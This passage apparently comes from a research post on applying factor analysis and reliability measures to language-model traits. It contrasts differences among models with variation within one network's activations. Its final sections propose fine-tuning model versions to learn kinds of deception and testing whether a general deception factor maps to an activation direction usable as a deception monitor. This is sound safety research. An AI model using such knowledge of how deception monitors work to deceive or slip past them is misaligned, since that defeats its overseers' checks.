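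Reliability can be high despite poor fit because omega hierarchical is calculated as if the factor model were correct. Sühr and colleagues calculated it from one-factor models, which treat everything the items share as general. Doing the same with the made-up test of nine ability items would give about 0.8 instead of the correct 0.63. Language models' answers can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to the trait. On another questionnaire, these language models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

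The models are old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. But the arithmetic applies to any model, so researchers should check the factor model's fit before they interpret omega, including when they calculate it from activations.

### Differences among models and variation within one

The faster runners in a race may have slower pulses than the others because they are fitter, even though each runner's own pulse rises with speed. Psychometricians separate differences among people from variation within a person because the two can follow different or even opposite patterns.

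The same separation applies to language models. Let $x_{imt}$ be the score of model $m$ on trait $i$ when it processes text $t$. This score is the model's average for the trait, $\mu_{im}$, plus a deviation $d_{imt}$ for that text. If every model processes the same number of texts, the covariance between two traits over all models and texts is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu_i, \mu_j) + \overline{\mathrm{Cov}(d_i, d_j)}$$

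where the bar denotes an average over models. The studies above analyse the first term, because they give each model or altered version one score per test. A factor analysis of one network's activations would analyse the second. Neither term determines the other, so a strong general factor in one is compatible with no general factor in the other.

Larger models tend to be better at both translation and arithmetic, so the two abilities correlate across models. Within one network, features for French text and for arithmetic would seldom be active on the same token, and their activity might correlate slightly negatively, as it does for latents representing different dog breeds. A network's size is fixed, so the part of the general factor that reflects size cannot be a direction along which its activations vary.

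A network could also have a general feature that comparing models would not reveal. If every model had a direction for deception and deceived equally often, a factor would have no differences to explain. The near-zero correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness is therefore no evidence that a network lacks a general feature for harm or deception.

Sühr and colleagues ask whether a language model counts as one person or as a population of possible respondents. Without personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave almost the same answers every time, even at settings that add randomness, which left almost no variation to factor-analyse. Adding personas produced variation, but the resulting factors may describe how a model portrays differences between people.

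Hunter and colleagues made the most direct comparison between behaviour and activations, using an earlier set of traits and 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B. For each version, they measured how fine-tuning had moved the average activation on 50 neutral prompts. All the versions had moved partly in the same direction, and this shared movement made up about half the length of a typical change. Once they removed it, the changes for traits that were opposites in behaviour pointed no further apart than those for random pairs of traits. Empathy was the only one of the six behavioural factors from the earlier data that reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

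The test may have missed directions for the other factors. Neutral prompts may not activate features for narcissism or cooperation, and the three factors that replicated across models came from later data. Still, the result shows that we can't assume a behavioural factor has a matching direction, even when all the "persons" are versions of one network.

### A study that would link the two levels

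A better test would start with several hundred fine-tuned versions of one model. This seems feasible because Hunter and colleagues used only 50 demonstrations to train each trait. Some versions would learn particular kinds of deception, and others would train on neutral material to show which changes come from fine-tuning itself.

The researchers would score every version's behaviour on several tests of each kind of deception. They would also record each version's activations on texts that involve those kinds of deception, and project the activations onto several directions for each kind, computed from the original model. A two-level factor model could then estimate one set of loadings for differences between versions and another for differences between texts within a version. Tucker's congruence coefficient would measure how closely the two sets match.

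Matching loadings would only show a correlation, so the last step would be to find the direction in the activations that best predicts a version's score on the general behavioural factor, check it on versions left out of the search, and then shift the original model's activations along it. If the factor corresponds to that direction, every kind of deception should increase, roughly in proportion to its loading. If only one or two kinds increased, the general factor would just summarise how the versions differ, and the direction would be a poor basis for a deception monitor.
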